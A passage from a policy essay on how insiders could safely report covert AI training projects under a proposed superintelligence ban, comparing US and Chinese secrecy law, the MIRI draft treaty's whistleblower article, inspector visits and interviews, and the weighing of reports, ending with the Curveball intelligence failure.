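The bill seems to protect suppliers' staff only partly. It forbids retaliation by anyone who pays a person for their work. If an electrician reported a hidden data centre, the firm that employed her could not lawfully fire her for it. But the AI company that hired the firm does not pay her directly, so it could apparently cancel the firm's contract. Her employer would then have a strong reason to discourage her from reporting again.

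Finally, the bill does not mention equity, which is a large part of many AI researchers' pay. Employees of private companies usually can't sell their shares freely and depend on sales the company organises. A company can therefore punish employees by taking back their shares or leaving them out of a sale, without dismissing them. Sayidali and colleagues think Congress could fix part of this with one sentence stating that taking back equity is unlawful retaliation.

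Most employees with a concern will probably raise it within their company before they turn to the law. According to SEC figures cited by AIWI, about three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards in the 2021 financial year had first raised the problem internally. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, compared the whistleblowing systems of leading AI companies in 2025 and called on all of them to publish their policies, which would let employees see where a complaint goes before they make one. But an internal complaint about a covert project would warn the people running it. Grassley's bill protects internal complaints but doesn't require them, so an employee could go straight to a regulator.

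### An engineer reports a banned training run

Suppose a treaty with the MIRI draft's limits is in force and the United States has joined it, but Congress has not changed federal whistleblower laws. An engineer at a California company schedules jobs on its AI chips. She notices that one job, labelled as a hardware test, will use 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the draft's threshold for prohibited training. She sends the job's records to the international inspectorate. The company works out who sent them and fires her.

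SB 53's special protections would not help her. She isn't responsible for safety risks, and the law covers reports to regulators, the Attorney General or management, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*, but not reports to a foreign or international body. The company might not fall under the law either, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, 20 times the size of this run.

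Laws that protect reports of illegality look more promising, but a treaty often does not bind private companies until a legislature turns it into national law. Until then, the company could argue that the engineer had not reported a crime. She might also face a lawsuit for revealing trade secrets. Federal law lets people give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but it doesn't mention international inspectors.

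She would be safer today taking the records to a state or federal authority, particularly if they also showed that the company had broken an American law. The government could then inform the inspectorate. This might work well if the company was deceiving the government too, but it would fail if officials wanted the run to continue. Even honest officials might take weeks to pass the records on.

Grassley's bill would put her in a better position because it would cover her whatever her job was. If Congress had also made it a federal offence to break the treaty's limits, she could report a violation without having to argue about how dangerous the model was. Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence without waiting for a treaty. WLRN reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently forbid companies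 to develop or deploy it. If both bills passed, an employee could report a company's superintelligence project to an American regulator as a violation of federal law.

Her protection would still be uncertain because she reported to an international inspectorate. The bill protects reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" and does not say that the agency has to be American, so her lawyer could argue that the inspectorate qualifies. But she would not find out whether a court agreed until long after she had reported, and few people would want to risk their career on that.

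A law implementing the treaty could remove this doubt by naming the inspectorate as a body anyone may report to. It should protect people who answer inspectors' questions as well as those who approach the inspectors themselves. It would also have to make the disclosure legal. Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts, so an employer might argue that the engineer lost her protection when she sent trade secrets abroad. The inspectorate would need to keep those secrets confidential, or companies would have good reason to oppose the law.

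The same law could fill the gaps in the federal proposals by covering unpaid testers and suppliers' staff, punishing companies that impose silencing agreements, and protecting employees' equity. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that legislation include notices to employees and requirements for the agencies that receive reports.

Even a well-written law would be slow to protect an employee who reports a violation. Under Grassley's procedure, she might wait six months before she could go to court, and the Department of Labor would tell her employer about her complaint. A training run on a few hundred chips could finish in that time. She would need money, and perhaps a new job, long before a court awarded her anything. The implementing law could provide emergency payments while her case continued, which would most help staff with little savings.

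None of these American laws would protect an engineer at a company in China, although a ban would need reports from there just as much. In 2025 someone who claimed to work for the Chinese company Huawei published a long account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. According to AIWI, the writer alleged that a team at Huawei had taken competitors' models and disguised where they came from. A research group had separately found that one of Huawei's models was unusually similar to one made by Alibaba. Huawei acknowledged using open-source work as a reference and called this common practice. Outsiders could not have checked for this similarity if Huawei had kept its model secret.

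## What if the government itself runs the secret project?

Whistleblower laws rely on the government wanting to hear about wrongdoing. If the government ordered a banned training run, the regulator who receives the report works for the violator. The government also decides what is secret, investigates leaks, and prosecutes leakers. It may treat a report to an international inspectorate as espionage, because most of the inspectors would be foreigners.

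Governments can also hide a project better than companies can. They can classify the work, vet everyone who joins, and pay for the chips from a secret part of the defence budget. The United States and China, which would lead the coalition in the MIRI draft, are the countries best placed to break the ban.

### What could an American insider legally do?

Suppose an engineer at an American government laboratory learns that a classified project is training a model far above the treaty's limit. The Espionage Act of 1917 protects information about national defence, a term that courts interpret broadly enough to include almost any secret military AI project. Copying such information is a crime if the person has reason to believe it will be used to harm the United States or "to the advantage of any foreign nation". Evidence that America was violating the treaty would be to China's advantage, so a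 prosecutor could use this clause against the engineer even if she only wanted to save the treaty.

She would also commit a crime by deliberately giving the information to anyone "not entitled to receive it". The maximum sentence is ten years, according to LSU's *Espionage Act*. A relative who knowingly hid her could also get ten years. The penalty for passing defence information to a foreign government is death or any prison term up to life, according to PolicyRisk's *Gathering or Delivering Defense Information to Aid Foreign Government*. An inspectorate is not a foreign government, but that section also covers giving information to a foreign country's citizens. American courts have not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public.

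She does have legal ways to report the project inside the government. Staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Other federal employees can also take classified complaints to an inspector general.

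These channels work less well when the complaint concerns the president. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found it urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress received it about six weeks after the officer filed it, which is more than half the time the 400-chip project described earlier would need to pass the treaty's limit. Trump later dismissed the inspector general.

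If the complaint did reach Congress, the committees could hold hearings or cut off the project's money, but they might instead support the project and keep quiet. A single member could still reveal it, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read part of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. Finding a member willing to do this is the closest thing a whistleblower has to a legal way of getting information about a classified American project to the outside world.

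None of the channels leads to an international inspectorate. Congress or the president could create such a channel fairly easily by declaring that inspectors are entitled to receive certain information. But if the declaration were an executive order, a president running a covert project could withdraw it, perhaps in secret.

### How does Chinese law treat the same report?

An engineer at a Chinese government laboratory who sent a secret superintelligence project's records abroad would break China's State Secrets Law. The law covers matters that concern national security and interests, that officials have classified by a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. The legislature kept this broad definition when it revised the law in February 2024, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024).

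She could also be guilty of espionage. The definition in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) includes illegally providing secrets, or any other data "related to national security or interests", in collusion with an overseas institution, which does not have to be a spy agency. NCSC, the American government's counterintelligence centre, warns that the wording is vague enough to cover any document. NCSC has an interest in making China sound dangerous, but the text supports its reading.

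The engineer could complain to Communist Party or government bodies, and China's constitution gives citizens a right to report officials who break the law. But the Party's Central Committee directs counterespionage work. If the Party's leaders had approved the project, she would have nobody above them to tell.

China already has the kind of citizen reporting that Szilard and Rotblat wanted, but for the opposite purpose. Anyone who discovers espionage must report it promptly. State security agencies must publicize their phone numbers and reporting websites, and keep informants' details confidential. Since June 2022 they have paid rewards at four levels, from under 10,000 yuan to over 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), Sixth Tone reported. A colleague who saw the engineer photographing a server could therefore earn a substantial sum by turning her in before she reported the project.

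| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a crime to give the records to foreign inspectors? | Yes, if they concern national defence | Yes, if they concern national security or interests |
| What is the heaviest penalty? | Death | Death |
| Whom can the insider legally tell? | Inspectors general and, through them, Congress | Party and government bodies |
| Must others report her as a suspected spy? | Staff with security clearances must | Everyone must |
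| Can the government reward them? | Yes | Yes |
| Can she travel abroad? | Usually, but staff with clearances must report trips in advance | Only with approval, if officials consider her important enough |

American and Chinese laws differ less than the two political systems do, but China enforces its law more harshly. The United States has not executed anyone for espionage since the Rosenbergs in 1953. In 2016 Chinese state television announced a death sentence for Huang Yu, a computer technician who had sold secret documents to a foreign country. An American defendant would also have an independent judge, a jury and a press free to report on the case.

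### Can AI researchers leave the country?

China has long controlled foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and the heads of state companies. In May 2026, The Straits Times published a Bloomberg report, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which said that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now also needed approval to travel abroad. Officials chose people by their importance to the country as well as their seniority. The report relied on unnamed sources, who did not know how many people the limits would affect.

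The government has since gone further. A decree that took effect on 15 September lets officials ban people from leaving the country if they have broken rules on exporting technology and might endanger China's "technological security". The decree sets no maximum length for these bans, and officials need not tell the person if that could affect national security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Two weeks later, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

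The new limits are reportedly meant to stop know-how from reaching the United States, and nothing suggests that China wants to hide a treaty violation. But the limits would still obstruct whistleblowers, because most of the known insiders who exposed weapons programmes first spoke while abroad. Chang got his family out of Taiwan before he fled, and a Chinese executive covered by the limits would need the government's permission to do the same.

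A treaty might even give governments an excuse for such limits. In an essay on countries that refuse to join the agreement, MIRI proposes discouraging researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to "rogue states", and notes that the United States already does this with staff at important scientific research offices. The policy makes sense for keeping expertise from countries outside the ban, but a government running a covert project could use it to keep its own researchers at home. The treaty could reduce this risk by guaranteeing researchers and their families the right to visit other member countries.

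### Would the treaty watch America more closely?

If Americans are more willing to report violations than Chinese insiders are, a treaty that relies on reports will detect American cheating more often. Suppose each country has a secret project with 500 insiders that lasts two years. At the illustrative report rate of 0.1 per cent per insider per year, the American project has a 63 per cent chance of producing a report. If Chinese insiders report at a tenth of that rate, the Chinese project has a 10 per cent chance.

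The difference also affects how inspectors should interpret an absence of reports. If they initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that each country has such a project, two years without a report should lower their estimate to about 8 per cent for the United States but only to 18 per cent for China. The system would reassure China much more than it would reassure the United States, and American senators could reasonably ask why they should ratify it.

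Supporters can reply that closed states have also produced important defectors. The tenfold gap is only an assumption, and history offers little basis for a better figure. Grimes's method gives a report rate of about 1 in 650,000 per person per year for the Soviet biological programme, which had about 30,000 staff and 15 years of secrecy. His estimate for the American surveillance programme that Snowden exposed was 1 in 244,000. Taiwan was under martial law for most of its nuclear programme, but the same method gives a rate of about 1 in 32,000 for its 1,100 staff over 20 years, which is higher than the American rate.

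These estimates are as rough as Grimes's own, but they suggest that staff on a classified American project might be almost as unlikely to speak out as staff on a Chinese one, because secrecy law and vetting affect them more than living in a free society does. Defectors who come forward after 15 or 20 years would still be too late to help enforce a ban on superintelligence, and China's new travel limits would make it harder for them to leave the country.

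### Could foreigners see what citizens can't report?

A covert project may depend on suppliers outside its own country. If China ran one, a Taiwanese salesperson or Dutch maintenance engineer who noticed a suspicious order could report it from their own country without breaking Chinese law. The United States also depends on foreign suppliers, including Taiwan's TSMC, so foreign workers could report on a covert American project too.

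It would become less useful if China made more of its own equipment. In a separate essay on cheating by countries in the agreement, MIRI acknowledges that China's emerging domestic supply chain produces some notable AI chips. A government could also use chips it had bought before the treaty.

Chinese citizens working abroad are another possible source, but the government can sometimes still reach them. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reported that in March 2026 officials summoned two Singapore-based co-founders of the AI company Manus to a meeting in Beijing, questioned them about the company's sale to Meta, and told them they could not leave China. Researchers with relatives in China would have even more reason to stay silent.

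A classified American project would employ few foreigners, because security clearances normally go only to citizens. Foreign researchers at American companies might still notice that colleagues had disappeared into government work.

### Can spies make up the difference?

Other countries' intelligence services can look for a secret project without the suspected government's permission. Baker and colleagues think countries with weak services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each would want to catch the other. They note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. MIRI's essay on non-members proposes combining intelligence with whistleblowers' reports, and allowing challenge inspections within 24 hours if there is a credible concern.

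This combination could help insiders in closed states. If satellite images or intercepted messages had made inspectors suspicious, an engineer would only need to confirm the address, much as Chang corroborated what the CIA already mostly knew. Her report could be short, and the inspectorate would not have to reveal that it had received one.

Spying is also difficult where the inspectorate most needs help. Former American officials told the press that China had killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA informants between 2010 and 2012. An agency with a good source may withhold evidence to protect that source, which leaves other countries to decide whether to trust the agency's claim. The two governments might also prefer copying each other's covert projects to reporting them, especially if both were cheating.

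Close cooperation with intelligence services could put genuine whistleblowers in more danger. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq, to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. A government accused of violating the ban could cite this case to justify arresting someone for talking to inspectors. A safer policy would be for the ban's inspectorate to accept information from intelligence services but never give them its informants' names.

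### Would a state ever make such reports legal?

Governments have been reluctant to put treaties above their own secrecy. When Congress wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Giving citizens the right to report secret weapons work to foreigners would be a bigger concession, because the government could not decide case by case what inspectors learned.

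MIRI's essay on cheating argues that this reluctance would disappear if leaders understood the danger. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept invasive checks, spend billions of dollars improving them, and insist that other countries accept them too. They would threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any government that could not prove its innocence, which the essay calls "verification at gunpoint". Compared with that threat, changing a secrecy law would be a small concession.

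States have changed their minds about inspections before. The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors for decades, then agreed in a 1987 treaty to let Americans into its missile sites. But the two governments had agreed on a list of those sites, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not give Soviet engineers general permission to tell Americans about others.

The argument also depends on leaders fearing their own project as much as everyone else's. A president might believe that a Chinese superintelligence would be catastrophic but that American scientists could control one. Such a president would want a strict treaty but would also have a reason to break it.

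Threatening to destroy a country's data centres could also discourage insiders from reporting violations. An engineer might report one if she expected an inspection, but not if she thought it might lead to an air strike on the building where her friends worked. The government would also have more to lose from exposure, so it would probably watch its staff more closely. MIRI's essay on non-members proposes starting with sanctions and escalating gradually, which should reassure insiders somewhat.

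Opponents can point out that a dishonest government could sign the law and still intimidate its staff, for example by arresting a whistleblower for tax fraud. Refusing would attract suspicion, so a government planning to cheat would have a strong reason to sign, and its signature would be poor evidence of its honesty. Iraq formally accepted private interviews in 2002, but its scientists still refused them.

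The law would still be useful for people outside the project. A clerk at a power company who noticed a large unexplained load would be safer reporting it if the law allowed it, and a government cannot watch every clerk as closely as it watches its researchers. Inspectors could also judge a government by whether AI researchers and their families were free to travel, and whether employees came to the regular private meetings that Baker and colleagues recommend. A government that stopped employees from attending would be breaking a rule where inspectors could see it.

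States would accept a narrow exception to secrecy law more easily than a general right to reveal secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest letting insiders describe a violation and say where to look, without handing over models, data or code. American law already depends on whether the recipient is "entitled" to the information, and Chinese law on whether someone provided it "illegally". Either country could therefore protect reports to the inspectorate while keeping the rest of its secrecy law. However, its leaders could later withdraw that protection, and an engineer on a secret project might not find out until they arrested her.

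## How would a treaty let insiders report safely?

Scher and colleagues point out that neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the inspection agreements based on it would protect an informant whose government decided to retaliate. Article X of their draft treaty, the MIRI draft, tries to provide this protection under a ban on superintelligence.

The article protects employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information, whereas California's law gives its special protections only to selected safety staff. The article also covers relatives and close associates who help with a report or are endangered by it. This would have included Chang's wife, who knew nothing about his work for the CIA.

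The article protects anyone who, in good faith, gives the coalition or any member state credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It covers reports of concealed chips, undeclared data centres, prohibited training or research, attempts to evade verification, false declarations, and any other activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction.

Member states would have to prevent all retaliation, from dismissal and blacklisting to cancelled visas, imprisonment and violence. Confidentiality agreements could not be enforced against a protected report. A state that mistreated a whistleblower would violate the treaty, and the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, could respond by demanding more monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. National laws cannot impose such penalties on a government. But the council would start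 with only two members, the United States and China, so either could help judge its own treatment of a whistleblower.

### What the clauses leave open

The draft might not prevent a trial for espionage, even though its list of forbidden retaliation includes criminal actions. The article cancels only contracts that forbid reporting, and doesn't mention secrecy laws. A government could say that it was prosecuting the engineer for revealing a state secret, as it would anyone, and not for blowing the whistle. A clause stating that a protected report breaks no national law would be much harder to get around.

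People who have worked on a covert project also risk punishment for their own part in it. The draft requires each country to punish restricted research, and Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe. They suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Article X doesn't specify whether reporting a project would spare a researcher who had worked on it.

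The treaty doesn't offer whistleblowers money. Its drafters considered letting states compensate them, but noted that this "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". They also left out a legal duty to report violations, which Rotblat had wanted, so an engineer who came forward could not say that the treaty required it.

The draft is more generous with asylum. Members would have to offer protection to whistleblowers and their families, issue safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their journey. The 1951 Refugee Convention already covers people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted", but the authors think states may need to amend or supplement it so that it clearly covers people who report on AI. They also cite two American laws as precedents. One from 1949 lets the country admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and one from 1992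 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

Numbers like these would probably be more than enough, since few people are likely to report a covert project. Getting out of the country is harder, because a safe-conduct document works only if border guards respect it, and an insider who showed one would reveal that she had reported. She would be safer leaving on an ordinary trip and asking for asylum on arrival, as long as her family could travel too.

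### Who would read the report?

The draft's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would run secure channels through which people could report anonymously. Member states would run their own channels connected to the Body. Everyone handling a report would have to protect the whistleblower's identity and reveal it only when "strictly necessary".

A later paragraph of the same article undermines this promise. It provides for the United States and China each to check compliance independently, and it requires the inspectorate to give both countries everything it receives, including reports, unfiltered. Read literally, it would send a Chinese engineer's account of a secret Chinese project straight to the Chinese government.

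The rule on identities might take precedence, and the inspectorate would then remove her name. But the people she accused would still receive her account and could often work out who had written it, as American officials feared Taiwan would do in Chang's case. The drafters presumably want each power to see all the evidence so that neither suspects the inspectorate of hiding any. That makes sense for chip registers and sensor readings, but whistleblowers' reports need an exception. Until the treaty had one, the engineer would do better to contact a smaller member state that she trusted, since the sharing rule applies only to the inspectorate.

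A second version of the treaty text is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its *Article X* has nearly identical whistleblower clauses but no rule about sharing everything with the two powers. Reports would go to an international agency, the ISIA, and a majority of its Executive Council could approve a challenge inspection, whereas the paper requires consensus. Both differences help the insider, because her report would be less likely to be handed to the government she accused, and that government could not block an inspection on its own unless it controlled half the votes.

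### Visiting the inspectors

Baker and colleagues note that encryption and anonymity tools such as Tor protect an insider's report as it crosses the internet, but can't stop her employer from filming her screen or using spyware to record what she types. They therefore propose that insiders meet inspectors in person, in a building that the inspectors control.

The treaty would require employers to send all relevant staff at regular intervals to a building where they could report violations privately, so that no one would attract suspicion by going alone. The building could be close to the workplace to keep trips short.

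The employer might try to send only loyal staff, or actors. Inspectors would check the visitors against published papers and social media profiles, test whether they knew what people in their jobs should know, and consider whether the number of staff was normal for the work. Anyone the employer had told to play a part could also reveal the deception once inside.

Every visit would last the same amount of time, because if most people left after 20 minutes and one stayed for two hours, the employer would know whom to question.

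During the visit, the employee would privately check her employer's declaration. The inspectors would take a cryptographic hash of the declaration without reading it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. By comparing this hash with that of the declaration they had received elsewhere, the inspectors could tell whether the employer had shown its staff a different version.

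An inspector who found something wrong could describe it only in outline. Both sides would also agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, and employees could tell their employer if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets. These limits should make companies and governments more willing to accept the visits. But they also give the employer a legitimate reason to question staff about what happened during the inspection.

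Baker and colleagues don't say how often people should go. If 500 employees each made a half-hour visit once a month, the visits would take 3,000 hours a year, which two full-time interviewers could manage. Someone who discovered a violation would wait about two weeks on average for her next visit. If visits were twice a year, the average wait would be three months, longer than the 400-chip project described earlier would take to exceed the treaty's limit.

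### Why might the visits fail?

The visits conceal who spoke, but the employer can still narrow the suspects to those who knew the fact that reached the inspectors. If only four visitors knew it, each has a one-in-four chance of being the source, however many colleagues also made the trip. Compartmentalisation therefore makes informants easier to catch, as well as leaving them less to report. Inspectors could reduce the danger by acting on facts that many people know, such as an address, and not disclosing a test result that only four people saw.

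Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because everyone who understood the violation might be loyal enough to lie about it. They suggest using training, public support from political and industry leaders, rewards and asylum to encourage people to report, but they don't know whether this would be enough against a determined state. Nobody has tried the procedure on an AI project.

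Regular visits also work only for organisations that inspectors know about, because a secret laboratory sends no one. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this problem is stubborn because a state can give convincing evidence about what a declared team does, but can hardly prove that no other team exists. The visits are still useful if some visitors have friends in the secret laboratory, or used to work with people who have since moved there.

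### What can one state do alone?

Some of these protections would work even if the suspected country refused to cooperate. Wasil and colleagues count whistleblowing among the methods that don't need such cooperation, and list five ways to encourage it: legal protection for people in the AI industry, payment for verified information, secure anonymous channels, legal support with job protection, and cooperation between countries. But American and Chinese agencies can't protect engineers' jobs in each other's countries. Baker and colleagues say a state could run a whistleblower programme alone, but its most useful parts, such as regular meetings with employees, need the other side's help.

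| Measure | Can another state do it alone? | What the inspected state must agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for information | Yes | Nothing |
| Offer asylum | Yes, to people who have already left | Letting whistleblowers and their families leave |
| Run an anonymous online channel | Yes | Not blocking it or tracing its users |
| Interview researchers | Only those who are abroad | Access to people at home |
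| Protect jobs and cancel confidentiality agreements | No | Changing its own law |
| Hold regular visits with private checks of declarations | No | Making employers take part |
| Place auditors inside organisations | No | Letting them in and allowing them to stay |

Measures that don't need the consent of an insider's government mainly help people who can travel or who aren't being watched, such as a supplier's clerk. The staff at the centre of a covert project are the most closely watched, and they depend on measures that their government has to accept.

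Researchers disagree about how much whistleblower programmes and interviews would help. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are the most optimistic. They rate both as highly feasible and ready in under a year, while most of the technical methods they review would need years of research. They also expect both to work, and point out that people can check loosely worded promises, whereas many technical methods can only verify narrow claims about a model. Their ratings assume that governments strongly want an agreement.

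Harack and colleagues would rather rely on monitoring chips. They think that tracking the relevant people is probably infeasible, and that a state can't reliably verify from outside whether another state is following rules on AI development. Evidence about what key staff are doing might also expose military secrets. The two papers partly address different questions, since governments could set up a reporting programme within months and still receive no reports.

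The sources that support regular meetings are also not fully independent of one another. Wasil and colleagues thank Baker for suggesting the meetings, and Scher and Thiergart cite his team's then-unpublished work as the earlier research on whistleblower programmes. Scher also co-wrote the MIRI draft and the sceptical paper by Harack and colleagues. These researchers are a small group developing one another's ideas, and none of their papers tests whether insiders would speak.

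### How should inspectors conduct interviews?

Interviews can reveal a violation by accident, even when nobody chooses to blow the whistle. For example, two engineers who have agreed to lie may give different answers when inspectors separately ask them which building they worked in last March. Baker and colleagues think groups would find it hard to keep up a false story convincingly, but can't say how often inspectors would notice.

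The MIRI draft proposes that the United States and China interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in related fields. It would let the researcher's home state oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct". That oversight would recreate a problem UN inspectors faced in Iraq, where scientists had good reason to fear speaking when their own government could hear them. Scher and Thiergart instead recommend neutral locations and guarantees of safety.

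The home state's concern is reasonable, because an interviewer from a rival power might try to recruit the researcher as a spy or extract commercial secrets. Its officials could prevent that without listening to the answers, by approving the questions beforehand and letting the researcher complain afterwards, as Baker and colleagues suggest for the visits. Using an interviewer from a third country would also make recruitment less likely.

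Baker and colleagues accept that a more reliable lie detector than exists today could make it harder to lie in interviews, but they decline to recommend developing one because governments could abuse it. A covert project could use it to screen recruits for doubts, or to ask all employees after each inspection whether they had told the inspectors anything. Lie detectors might therefore do more to protect a covert project than to expose it.

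Even an accurate lie detector would flag many honest people as liars. Suppose inspectors interviewed 1,000 researchers, ten of whom were hiding a violation, and the machine flagged 90 per cent of the liars and 5 per cent of those telling the truth. It would flag nine liars and about 50 honest researchers. Inspectors could use the results to decide whom to interview again, but they couldn't treat them as proof.

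### Auditors who stay

Insiders could also talk to the American and Chinese auditors whom the MIRI draft would place in high-risk organisations, including projects whose lawful work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. Permanent inspectors are common in other industries. Scher and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant and American slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors present.

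An auditor who works in the building every day can notice things that would not come up in a half-hour interview, such as a team that stops coming to meetings or a locked room that uses a lot of electricity. Staff could also raise a worry in ordinary conversation before they were sure it was a violation. But the employer might see who talks to the auditor, so staff would still need the regular visits as a more private way to speak.

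Companies and governments would object strongly, because an American company would have to admit an auditor provided by the Chinese government, who might pass on its methods, and a Chinese company would face the same risk from an American auditor. Auditors may also grow friendly with the people they watch, so the inspectorate would need to rotate them. Wasil and colleagues warn that a violator could move the work to an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer, which would have no auditor.

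### How would an insider recognise a violation?

All these channels depend on the insider knowing she has something to report. Under a ban defined only by capability, she might not know, because she would have to predict whether a system would lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. Two competent researchers could disagree about the same test results. A cautious person would wait for clearer evidence, which might come only when the system was nearly finished.

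The MIRI draft reduces this problem by listing acts that people can observe. An insider could report a training run that is unmonitored or exceeds the computing limit, a group of undeclared chips, or a factory making chips without the required security features. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors might allow only methods on an approved list, so an engineer could check her team's methods against it without needing an opinion about superintelligence.

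Suppose a clerk at a company that assembles AI servers handles an order for 300 new chips. The treaty requires the inspectorate to track every new chip until it reaches a declared facility. Her manager tells her to record these as scrap and send them to an undeclared warehouse. She doesn't know who the buyer is or what the chips are for, but hiding them is a violation even if the buyer only wants to run an old chatbot. She can give the inspectorate an order number, a date and an address, which are all easy to check.

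Restricted research is much harder to recognise. For example, a researcher might work at a company that uses AI to discover drugs, which the draft explicitly permits. Her team finds a way to train its protein model with a tenth of the usual computing power, and her manager asks her to try the method on a small language model for comparison. The test takes two days on eight H100s. Anyone may own that many without monitoring, and the test uses only about a seventh of the computing power that would require approval, even if the chips run at the high speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

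The draft restricts research that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed to develop highly capable general-purpose systems. The method may do that if it works on large language models, but the research is lawful if it works only on proteins. One small test can't show whether the method would work on large language models, because many ideas that succeed at a small scale fail at a larger one. She also can't tell whether her manager is curious or has begun a covert project, since the request would look the same either way.

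Under the draft treaty, a researcher who thinks a project may be using a restricted method could describe the method without accusing anyone. A Research Controls division within the inspectorate would answer researchers' questions about what counts as restricted and revise the definition as the field changed. Each country would also have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries. If the researcher's own government was behind the project, she would need to go directly to the division.

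Her legal position would still be uncertain, because Article X protects people who report violations or a risk of extinction. If the division decided that the research was allowed, her employer could fire her and argue that she had reported neither. The treaty should protect anyone who asks in good faith whether work is permitted, whatever the answer is.

The division could make her decision easier by publishing a detailed list of forbidden methods, but violators could also learn from it which ideas looked most promising. American nuclear law has a similar problem. It treats information about weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and leaves officials to decide exactly where the boundary lies. People without access to the secrets may not know when they have crossed it.

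A better solution may be to use the draft's distinction between prohibited research, which nobody may do, and controlled research, which governments must monitor and show to the division. If every test of a new training method on a general-purpose model counted as controlled, the researcher would only have to find out whether the division knew about her test. She could check during an ordinary visit to the inspectors, much as she would check a declaration about chips. Governments would have to monitor more lawful research, though, and Scher and colleagues want to keep that monitoring as narrow as they can.

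## Could inspectors confirm a report in time?

An insider who reaches the inspectorate safely still has to convince it. Officials will waste inspections and offend innocent governments if they trust every accusation, but if they wait for proof, they may get it only after the project has finished.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how far one report should change an inspector's mind. Suppose inspectors start with a 5 per cent estimate that a certain country is hiding a violation. If it is, there is a 40 per cent chance that somebody reports it this year, which is about what 500 insiders would produce at the illustrative report rate. If it isn't, there is still a 5 per cent chance that somebody sends a mistaken or malicious report. With these invented figures,

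P(violation | report) = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.30

The answer is low because honest countries are much more common in this example. Among 1,000 countries like this one, 50 would be cheating, and 20 of those would produce a report. About 48 of the 950 honest countries would also produce one.

A report is eight times as likely if there is a violation as if there is not, so each independent report multiplies the odds of a violation by eight. The odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 8 to 19 after one report. A second, independent report raises them to 64 to 19, a probability of about 77 per cent. A year of silence lowers the probability only from 5 to about 3 per cent, because a real project would have a 60 per cent chance of staying unreported.

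The second report has this effect only if its author learned of the violation independently. Suppose an engineer tells a colleague and a journalist about a hidden data hall, and both contact the inspectorate. If the engineer was mistaken, both reports are wrong. The journalist's message would have arrived whether or not the story was true, so it leaves the probability at 30 per cent. If the inspectors can't tell where the second report came from, and think there is an even chance that it repeats the first, they should raise their estimate only to about 36 per cent.

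### Curveball

American intelligence agencies failed to allow for this before the invasion of Iraq. In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, arrived in Germany and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories that made biological weapons. The Germans passed his account to the American Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about a hundred reports based on it. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that nearly all of the American intelligence on the mobile laboratories came from him.

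Other sources seemed to support his account. When Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, described the laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003, he also cited three other sources. One of them had come through an Iraqi exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that this source was making things up, but it did not withdraw his report, and analysts kept using it.

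The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball, and only one American official met him before the war. That official doubted him, and a German officer warned the CIA in late 2002 that he might be a fabricator. Powell heard about none of this. Satellite images also showed a wall blocking the path the trucks supposedly took at one site. Analysts suggested Iraq had put it there to deceive them.

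After the invasion, investigators found that Curveball had been abroad at the time of the accident he claimed to have witnessed at the site. In 2004, Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence called the reports on mobile laboratories seriously flawed. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied, and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

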